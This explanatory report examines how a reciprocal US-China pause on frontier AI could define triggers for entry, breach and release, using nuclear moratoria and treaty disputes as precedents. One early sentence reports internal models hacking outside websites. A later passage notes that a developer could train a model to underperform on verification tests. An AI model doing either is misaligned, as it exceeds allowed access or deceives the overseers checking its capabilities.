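# Defining rival conduct that triggers or ends a reciprocal AI pause

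## What a reciprocal AI pause is and what its triggers do

A reciprocal AI pause is a halt or limit on the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) that one state keeps only while its rival does the same. The two states are nearly always the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. No such pause is in force between them, but there are proposals, some published drafts, and a recent diplomatic dialogue that has so far dealt with other topics.

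A reciprocal AI pause ends when one side stops believing that the other is keeping it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes two unilateral pauses. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, and both stopped training their new models for a while. Each largely resumed training once it had strengthened its safeguards and judged them good enough.

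A government would want the condition if it thinks that both sides pausing is better than both sides racing, and that pausing alone is the worst outcome. It will then pause only if it expects the rival to pause, and stay paused only while it still expects that. If it would secretly prefer to race while the rival pauses, it also has a standing temptation to cheat, restrained mainly by the prospect that the rival will notice and resume. In both cases, the decision depends on what each government believes about the other's conduct.

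US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that one can take this optimistically, as a hint that Chinese cooperation would change the American position, or pessimistically, as a sign that nothing would. Taken literally, the remark makes China's refusal to pause the obstacle, but it leaves open what China would have to do to count as pausing. President Donald Trump has given a different reason. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That objection is harder to answer because, however carefully an agreement is drafted, a state that values its lead above a mutual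 halt loses by pausing even if its rival complies perfectly.

### Pledges, understandings and treaties

In the loosest form of reciprocal pause, each government separately and publicly pledges to halt for as long as the other does. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev cut short-range nuclear weapons in roughly this way in 1991, within weeks and without a treaty. Such pledges can be made quickly, but each side writes its own terms. Washington might promise to stop training runs above a certain size while Beijing promises to stop "dangerous" models, and each could keep its word yet think the other was cheating.

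In a political understanding, which goes a step further, the two governments negotiate common terms but do not make them legally binding. The US–China arrangement of September 2026 on AI incidents is of this type, though it does not concern a pause. Even there, the two sides published different names for the accompanying talks. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That difference does little harm, but it would do considerable harm to a pause if the two sides defined "training run" differently.

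A treaty binds both states in international law and gives them a single agreed text. It can also provide for inspections, a body to hear complaints, and rules for withdrawal. These rules often include a supreme-interest clause, which lets a party leave when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Several groups have published draft agreements of this kind. Treaties are slow to conclude. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify one, and AI capabilities can change a great deal during negotiations. Governments could begin with pledges and write the treaty later, but the pause would depend on those pledges until the treaty took effect.

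### Entry, breach and release

A pause of any form needs triggers, which are conduct or events that, under its terms, start it, count as breaking it, or allow the parties to resume.

An entry trigger starts the pause. It might be both governments confirming to each other that their companies have stopped every training run above an agreed size, or an alarming event that the two sides have described in advance. The Center for American Progress proposed something close to the latter before the September talks. It took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state television, which wanted any discussion of AI to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The Center urged the two governments to define such a threat narrowly, as one that would require both to slow down. Agreeing on the phrase would be easier than applying it, because each government has an obvious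 interest in finding that the other's best model is a security threat and its own is ordinary commerce.

A breach trigger is an act that breaks the pause, such as a company in one country starting a run above the agreed size after the entry date. A breach is a defection only if it is meant to gain an advantage. A company may instead breach the pause by miscounting its computation, or a government may do so by sincerely reading a clause differently from its rival. From outside, these breaches can look much like defections, at least at first.

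A release trigger ends the pause by agreement. The parties might resume when both accept the results of a safety test chosen beforehand, or on a fixed date. Without an agreed way to resume, a government that wants to do so has a strong reason to find that its rival has cheated. The parties should therefore settle the release trigger when they negotiate the pause, even if they would rather leave it for later.

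### How developers make a frontier model

A trigger could refer to part of the process developers use to make these models. They start with specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections that let many chips work on a single job.

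The first long job is pre-training, which can take months. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text, or token, over trillions of examples, while software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Post-training is any further training after that. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software reinforces whatever worked. Inference, the use of the model to answer questions or carry out work, comes after training. Developers can get better results from an existing model by using more computation each time they run it, which they call inference scaling.

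All of this can run on much the same hardware, which makes a pause hard to verify. An observer can't tell just from seeing a busy data center whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Engineers count the total computation of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for decimals. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

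C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit measures how quickly a stock of chips could do computing work, whereas FLOP measure the amount of work done.

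A cap on chips slows a forbidden training run without ruling it out. Assume that a developer uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, a plausible figure for a large run. Then 100,000 H100-equivalents deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The same run takes about 58 days with 50,000 chips and 290 days with 10,000. A cap on the size of runs would still let a state legally collect more chips and so shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to get from permitted activity to the prohibited result.

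Converting chips into H100-equivalents also hides some choices, such as how to measure performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100 by that measure, but its memory is larger and faster and it does better at inference. Negotiators who counted only peak speed would undervalue such chips if they were worried about inference. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

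Each state would watch the other partly through national technical means, meaning its own remote intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals collection. The term comes from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union each promised in their 1972 treaty on missile defenses not to interfere with the other's national technical means. A satellite can photograph a data center's cooling plant and power lines, but it can't show what the computers inside are calculating.

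### A data center begun before the pause

Suppose the United States and China begin a pause on March 1, and its main rule is "neither party shall expand its capacity for frontier training." On that day, China has a large site with 50,000 H100-equivalents in service and a half-built second hall with room for another 50,000. In August, American satellites show cooling units being installed at the second hall, and then heat coming off its roof.

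Washington counts working chips. The site had 50,000 on March 1 and now has 100,000, so it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days instead of 58. American officials consider this plainly an expansion.

Beijing dates a project from the decision to build it. It had committed the land, money and chips before March, and it understood the pause to ban new projects but allow the completion of old ones. Chinese officials add that the hall will run inference for customers, so it adds no training capacity. They also note that the Americans could see the half-built shell in February and signed anyway.

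Both readings are plausible, and both governments may be sincere. Each would make the other's argument if their positions were reversed. But if Washington now resumes training, Beijing will think Washington used a building it had always known about as an excuse to quit. Each government could then honestly say that the other defected.

Better wording would have settled in advance whether the hall was a breach, though every version has drawbacks. If the rule had barred each side from switching on more chips than it declared on March 1, the hall would be a breach as soon as its chips ran, whatever they were for, but someone would have to count chips indoors to prove it. If the rule had limited only training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the hall would be irrelevant until a developer used it for one, and a checker would need to know what the chips were computing. A ban on new construction, with a list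 of unfinished sites that each side may complete, is the easiest of these to check from orbit. It also concedes the most, because each side can finish whatever it has started and has good reason to break ground on as many sites as it can before the list closes.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold the next dialogue in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, Fortune reported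 in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The governments could one day use such a channel to ask about a suspected breach of a pause. But EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements did not specify which incidents would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi's November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced little on AI, at least in public. Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterward, he instead announced an agreement on military AI. By his account in AsiaOne, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second rule is much narrower than the first. The Chinese account, *Xi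 meets Trump...* (Xiong, ed., 2026), includes Xi's call for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but no military agreement. Neither account mentions a pause, a limit on training or a definition of an incident. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers. No pause is in force, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

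## How nuclear test pauses and arms treaties broke down over wording

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had many disputes like the imagined one over the half-built data center. These disputes had three main causes. In some, the text was unclear and each government read it in its own favor. In others, one government had evidence of a violation but couldn't show it without revealing its sources or methods. And sometimes a government wanted to be free of the limit and would have found a reason whatever the text said. Better drafting can remove the first cause and ease the second. It does little about the third, though it makes quitting harder to justify.

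### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The closest precedent for a reciprocal AI pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept from November 1958 to September 1961. Each government announced its own commitment and conditions without signing a common text, and the conditions didn't match.

The United States and the Soviet Union first disagreed about when a test pause should start. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it was stopping its tests, but said it might resume them if the United States went ahead with its next series. The Soviet Union had just finished an intense series, and the United States was about to begin one that it had announced long before. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.*, President Dwight Eisenhower (1958) complained that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the reservation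 "in small type". The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

In August Eisenhower offered in turn to withhold U.S. tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The talks were to open on October 31. That day the Soviet UN ambassador circulated a statement rejecting the offer (Sobolev, *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*). The Soviet government argued that a year was just long enough to analyze the last tests and prepare the next ones. It claimed the right to keep testing until it had carried out as many explosions since resuming as the United States and Britain had since March 31. By its count, the Americans alone had set off about fifty.

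Each side had picked a baseline that suited it. Halting on October 31 let the United States keep the results of its test series, while counting tests from March 31 entitled the Soviet Union to dozens more explosions. Two AI powers would have the same argument if one of them had finished a major training run the week before the pause began.

The United States and Britain stopped testing on October 31. The Soviet Union tested again on November 1 and November 3. These tests broke no Soviet promise, since Moscow had rejected the offer, but Eisenhower could reasonably treat his condition as met, even though the Soviet Union had been testing throughout October and so, strictly speaking, had nothing to "resume". On November 7, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any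 obligation, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". He added that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon do the same.

The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the halt lasted almost 34 months. If the American pledge had lapsed automatically at the first Soviet explosion, there would probably have been no moratorium. Eisenhower's wording allowed him to resume testing but did not require it, and he chose not to.

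#### Two readings of one pledge

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year. The Soviet government responded on August 28 with a pledge that had no end date. It would not resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", and only their resumption would release it from the pledge, according to the text in The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). Time pointed out that Washington could now either test first and take the propaganda loss or leave the suspension in place.

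In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said on December 29 that the American moratorium would expire on December 31. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance. It would also continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation". After the moratorium expired, the United States continued to refrain from testing, although it no longer promised to do so.

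In the spring of 1962, after the moratorium had collapsed, the two governments were still arguing in Geneva about whether Eisenhower's announcement had released the Soviet Union from its pledge not to test. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Fourth Meeting* (1962), the American negotiator Arthur Dean argued that the announcement changed nothing, because the Soviet pledge depended on whether the Western powers actually tested, not on whether they still promised not to. Dean also cited a Soviet warning from June 1960, almost six months after the announcement, that made sense only if the Soviet obligation still existed. The Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin had said that American nuclear explosions for seismic research would free his government from its obligation not to test.

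In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1962), Tsarapkin replied that Washington had repudiated the moratorium first, in December 1959. The Soviet Union had later done the same. He pointed to the shafts and tunnels the Americans had been digging for underground explosions, and to a $66 million budget for seismic research blasts that he considered weapons testing in disguise. Dean said Tsarapkin had also maintained that a state may drop a unilateral pledge whenever it likes, because it isn't a signed agreement. Dean answered that the United States would remember this the next time someone urged it to join an informal moratorium.

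Dean had the stronger argument on the text, because the pledge named one event that would end it and that event had not happened. But Tsarapkin's complaint has some merit on grounds of fairness, because from January 1960 the Soviet Union was promising to abstain while the United States was promising only to give notice. If a pledge depends on the rival's conduct, its maker stays bound even though the rival may already be preparing to leave. If it depends on the rival's promises instead, a press release could end it. The drafters of an AI pause would have to choose between these two triggers and say which they had chosen.

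#### The French tests

France exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara on February 13, 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. It was a NATO member and a Western power in any ordinary sense, but it was not a party to the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing.

The phrase "Western Powers" could mean only the United States and Britain, or it could include France. The Soviet statement of August 1959 discussed American and British declarations and offered those two governments a treaty, which suggests the narrower meaning. It also referred to powers that might "resume" testing, and France had not yet tested. But if the allies shared what they learned from tests, it would matter little to the Soviet military which of them had tested. According to a chronology from ICAAD, Khrushchev argued in September 1961 that the results of any NATO power's test went into a common NATO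 "pool".

Moscow did not treat the first French tests as ending its pledge. Tsarapkin first threatened to walk out and resume testing if France or another Western power tested again on May 15, 1961, after the fourth French test, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961). The American and British delegates denied helping the French or receiving their results. Dean pointed out the next year that France carried out no tests between this warning and the Soviet announcement of August 30. So even on the broad reading, the Soviet Union resumed testing although its most recently stated condition had not been met.

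#### Why the moratorium ended

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the decision to resume testing on the evening of August 30, Washington time, and the first test followed less than two days later, on September 1. President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests on September 5 in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), and they began on September 15.

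A secret American assessment from that week, the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), gives reasons for the Soviet decision to resume testing that have little to do with wording. Soviet designers needed tests, most urgently for missile defenses, and military leaders were pressing for them. The Western stand on Berlin added a political motive. The analysts thought that Moscow had probably decided in late July, and that it had been preparing test sites as a contingency "for many months". They also noted that by July or August the United States did not seem close to resuming, so the Soviets had to decide whether to go ahead without the Americans having gone first. If they were right, the Soviet government had been hoping that American tests would give it a trigger for its own, and it finally resumed without one.

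Some people in Washington also wanted to test. An American paper from the spring of 1961, in the State Department's records, discussed whether to resume weapons tests if the deadlock in Geneva continued, or to begin with nuclear explosions for seismic research. Tsarapkin had warned that the second option would free the Soviet Union to test. Burr and Montford (2003), historians who edited a collection of documents on the period, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides.

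A lack of evidence on both sides also did some damage. Dean told the committee that American instruments had recorded hundreds of seismic signals from Soviet territory during the moratorium, and that some could have been small underground explosions. The United States couldn't tell which, if any, were explosions, and it had no right to inspect. It kept quiet about its suspicions for fear of harming the talks, while many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were cheating. The CIA (1961) was still unsure that September, and wrote that if the Soviets had tested secretly, some of their new tests would exploit the results. Tsarapkin maintained that each country's own instruments were good enough to catch any test. Dean objected that instruments could detect a signal without identifying it as an explosion, and he was right about the small underground tests of the time.

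A better text could have named the states whose tests counted, which would have settled the argument over French tests. It could also have stated whether one side's announcement that it was free to test released the other. A clause requiring, say, six months' notice would have made the Soviet resumption an unmistakable breach and might have delayed it. A ban on preparing test sites would have covered more conduct, but both sides were preparing, and neither could see inside the other's tunnels. None of these changes would have removed the Soviet military's wish to test, and the main cause of the breakdown was that the Soviet government wanted to end the pause.

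### A moratorium that one side kept alone, 1985–87

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to lead by example with a pause in nuclear testing, but its terms were confusing even before he took it up. In April a message from Moscow to a private research center in Washington proposed a halt from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the center's deputy director called the wording "troublesome" because it left open whether the Soviets would stop regardless or only if the Americans did too. The TASS version suggested they would stop regardless, while the message itself made the halt depend on the other nuclear powers' acceptance.

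In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing on August 6 and hold off until January 1, 1986, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined because it wanted to go on testing its own weapons. Like Eisenhower in 1958, it also objected that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests. The Soviet Union still extended its halt several times. In the spring of 1986 it declared itself free to test after an American test, but it renewed the moratorium after the Chernobyl accident. In December it announced that it would resume after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26. The United States had carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt.

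There was almost no dispute about meaning here. The final trigger was about as clear as a trigger can be, since it covered one kind of act by one named state after a fixed date, and seismologists everywhere could detect that act. The trigger worked as written, but the moratorium still failed because the United States had never wanted to enter it. A state can use a pledge like this to show restraint and pressure a rival, but eighteen months of restraint did not change the American decision.

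### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 severely limited defenses against long-range missiles. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defense to build, taking years, and a country that had enough of them could add interceptors quickly. The negotiators therefore restricted these radars to lengthen breakout time. But the United States and the Soviet Union also needed radars to warn of an attack, so Article VI(b) allowed each to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its own territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior, and is easier to destroy. An agreed statement exempted large radars used to track objects in space or to help verify treaties.

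In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet land. The United States said it was an early-warning radar, which was forbidden at that location, while the Soviet Union said it was a space-tracking radar, which was allowed anywhere.

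Radars that watch for missiles and radars that track satellites look much alike from outside. Satellite photographs showed the radar's location and direction, but its legality also depended on its purpose, which they could not show. American analysts inferred the purpose from the antenna's angle, which suited watching for missiles from the northeast much better than tracking satellites. The argument was good, but it was still an inference, and Moscow could dispute it for as long as the radar remained switched off.

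In an internal note dated December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet Communist Party official who worked on arms control, acknowledged that the radar contradicted the article because its antenna faced into the country. He also wrote that his government had given the Americans numerous explanations about space, which the Americans were disputing. The note is in George Washington University's collection.

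The Soviet Union also made a counter-charge in *On the Krasnoyarsk Radar*, a paper from the same George Washington University archive. The United States had put a new radar into service at Thule, in Greenland, and was starting another at Fylingdales, in Britain, and neither place is on the periphery of American national territory. Washington replied that both sites had radars in 1972 and that it was only modernizing them. The treaty restricted what the parties deployed "in the future", but it did not make clear whether a new radar on an old site was a new deployment, so the Soviets had a respectable case on this point. That did not make Krasnoyarsk legal, but it let them propose that each side give up something.

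In 1987 the Soviets let an American congressional delegation tour the secret, unfinished radar site, but the dispute continued. At the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988, Moscow refused to dismantle the radar without linking the step to demands that Washington rejected, according to the American statement published by FAS (1988). A Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run it together to track deep space, and mentioned a Kremlin faction that strongly opposed destroying it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The chief American delegate held that dismantling it was the only remedy. Washington then declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, and considered calling it a "material breach", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. A material breach is a violation serious enough to let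 other parties suspend or end a treaty.

The Soviet Union gave up its position a year later. In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar, built at that site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). In October, six years into the dispute, he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

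A simpler rule barring every large radar of this type from the interior, whatever its purpose, would have shortened the dispute, because the photographs would have been enough to prove a violation. It would also have barred some legitimate space-tracking radars, unless the treaty listed them as exceptions. In the data-center example, a rule that ignored purpose would make China's defense, that the new hall would only run inference, irrelevant.

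But Katayev's note suggests that clearer wording would not have prevented the breach. Soviet officials understood the rule, and the exemption gave them a cover story. They wanted to keep the treaty because it limited American missile defenses, but they also wanted a cheaper radar. That motive fits none of the three causes very well. It also made this case the easiest to repair, because the radar was visible and not yet working, and by 1989 Gorbachev wanted a further arms treaty more than he wanted the radar.

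### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. For a cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, Article VII defined range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. A short test flight therefore did not prove that a missile was legal, because the missile might be able to fly farther.

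The same article made an exception for sea- and air-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty did not limit but which engineers often test from land first. A party could launch a cruise missile to any distance from a fixed stand at a test site, provided that it used the stand only for testing and did not intend the missile for ground-based use.

According to the United States, Russia used this exception to get around the ban. Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each flight could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Identifying this as a violation requires knowing that both flights used the same missile and that Russia always meant it for use on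 land.

The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. American officials said they had given Russia enough detail to identify it, including information about the tests. They would not publish the underlying intelligence, which might have revealed the sensors or people that supplied it. Russia took advantage of this, at first denying that it knew of any such missile and complaining that the Americans offered no proof. After Washington released the missile's designation, Russia admitted that it existed but denied that its range exceeded the treaty limit.

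In January 2019 the Russian defense ministry displayed a launcher and a missile canister outside Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers, slightly less than that of an older, legal missile. The United States and its NATO allies stayed away. The display couldn't prove the missile's range, which depends on its fuel and engine, and nobody offered to let inspectors measure those.

Russia made its own charges, the most substantial of which concerned the American missile-defense site in Romania. The site's launchers derived from the Mk 41, a shipboard launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment and had never launched an offensive missile from the ground. The two sides had reversed roles, with Russia now wanting to judge a launcher by its capability and the United States by its past use.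 On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. American officials said that the setup differed from the one in Romania, but Russia took the test as confirmation of its charge.

The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019 and gave formal notice that it would withdraw. Russia then suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended on August 2, after a dispute of about six years. By then, NATO governments, which had seen more of the intelligence than the public had, had backed the American finding that Russia violated the treaty. In a dispute over an AI pause, a state could also persuade its allies in private with evidence that it never shows its rival or the public.

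A better text could have closed the loophole that Coats described. The parties could have counted any missile launched from land as a ground-launched missile and tested their naval missiles only at sea. Or they could have exchanged flight data from every cruise missile test, as later treaties required for some ballistic missile tests. Either change would have burdened both sides, and neither would have helped if Russia had hidden the flights.

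It is harder to say whether anything could have saved the treaty. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that it bound Russia while other countries built the missiles it banned. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, he cited China's large and unrestricted missile force. All three causes were present in this case. An exception in the text made the dispute possible, secret evidence prolonged it, and by the end both governments had reasons to prefer being free of the limits. Like France in 1960, China made an agreement it had not joined less valuable to its participants.

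After 2019, Russia pledged not to deploy missiles of this class in a region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because it considered the 9M729 already deployed. In August 2025, Russia declared that American deployments in Europe and Asia had removed the conditions for its restraint.

### Zero yield and testing "on an equal basis"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but deliberately does not define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers suggested exempting small explosions, with limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons. They could not agree on a limit, and in 1995 the United States and France backed a ban with no exemptions. American officials call the result the zero-yield standard.

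A zero-yield standard needs some interpretation. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives crush a piece of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some atoms still split and release nuclear energy, but the United States considers such experiments legal. It considers any experiment that becomes supercritical, meaning that the chain reaction grows, a banned explosion, however small. The treaty doesn't contain this distinction. Other governments have endorsed a comprehensive ban in general terms, so laboratories may not all apply the same limit.

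The United States had itself used this gray area during the first moratorium. Between 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, which briefly became supercritical but released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The United States believed Eisenhower's phrase about laboratory-type experimentation covered them. Under the zero-yield standard, it would now call the same experiments violations.

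From 2019, the United States became the accuser. In May, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia "probably" was not keeping its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. When asked for more detail, he spoke of Russia's capability to conduct such tests. Two weeks later, his agency stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Russia denied it. The public saw no evidence, and perhaps none existed that outsiders could have checked, since a test with a yield of a few pounds inside an underground steel vessel may produce no signal that a distant seismometer can detect.

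The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The treaty's monitoring network operates, but its provision for on-site inspections is not in effect. In practice the ban rests on national moratoria, and each government has its own understanding of what it has given up, much as in 1959.

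On October 30, 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of "other countries testing programs". The United States had last set off a nuclear explosion in 1992. It was unclear what the new tests were meant to equal. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so he might have meant delivery systems, which the United States tests routinely. He might instead have meant secret low-yield explosions, and within days he said in an interview that Russia and China were testing underground without telling anyone. His energy secretary described the planned tests as "noncritical", which would have changed little. On November 5 Putin ordered his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, and repeated that Russia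 would respond if others tested.

The American case became more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and had tried to muffle its seismic signal. Another official later cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan. China denied the charge. The organization that runs the monitoring network reported two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but could not determine their cause from its data. Both were far below about 500 tons of TNT, the level at which it expects to detect and identify a test. Dean had made the same distinction between detecting and identifying in 1962.

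"On an equal basis" is a reciprocal trigger that permits the United States to do whatever its rivals are doing, but the only account of what they are doing is a classified American assessment. Russia and China can't tell from the phrase which of their acts would lead to an American test explosion, or what they could stop doing to prevent one. They will see the trigger as a pretext if they believe the accusation is false, and even if they know it is true, they can't tell how much the Americans have seen.

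A written definition would help with part of this. The nuclear powers could agree to draw the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a government that crossed it could no longer claim to have understood the limit differently. They could also let one another place radiation detectors near subcritical experiments. But no definition would make a five-pound explosion detectable from abroad. A limit set at the level distant seismometers can reliably identify would be far easier to enforce, but it would allow the small explosions that weapons designers find most useful.

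## Writing limits that a rival can check

Several of the nuclear disputes were about something the accuser could not see, such as what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for or how far the 9M729 could fly on a full tank. Drafters of an AI pause can avoid some similar disputes by choosing carefully what to limit. They could limit inputs (chips and the sites that house them), acts (training runs), results (what a finished model can do) or aims (what a developer is trying to build).

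A good limit meets five criteria. A breach should be observable by satellite, instrument or inspector. Detection should be timely, coming before the cheater gains much from the breach. The breach should be attributable to a particular state, and distinguishable from whatever the pause still allows. Finally, it should be hard for a state to keep to the limit's wording while defeating its purpose. A ban on large nuclear explosions does well on all five criteria, but no limit on AI does.

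### Four things to limit

Each government most fears the other's aims, but it can hardly check them. An international protocol on laser weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so a state may keep a laser that blinds people if its designers had some other purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such wording would not stop anyone from making the forbidden thing by accident. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their own draft treats any unauthorized development that breaks the numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so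 inspectors have only the numbers to check. But the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and two governments could argue about that phrase for years.

A limit on results would forbid models above some level of ability. It would track the danger more closely than any count of chips, and it would not go out of date as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues would have preferred such a limit but rejected it because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so a breach would be discovered only after the forbidden model existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also sets aside its ideal rule, under which states would allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The field's understanding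 of safety is too weak for that, so the paper uses the amount of computation in pre-training as a proxy.

Compliance with limits on results is also hard to observe. The rival needs access to the model, and a developer could train it to do poorly on the test. Even honest governments might be slow to notice a breach. In a discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, one commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that its national regulator had approved. Academics feel that the resulting model is smarter, but standard benchmarks don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter trusted governments far more to control chips and factories than to control ideas.

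A training run is a distinct act whose size can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors limits on computation because they are objective and apply before an uncontrollable capability appears. Their main weakness is that a run can pass the limit before inspectors arrive. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in seven hours. Monthly inspections would come too late. The draft therefore adds a much lower threshold, above which developers must report a run and get approval before starting it. Starting such a run without approval is a breach even if the run is still below the 10^24 limit.

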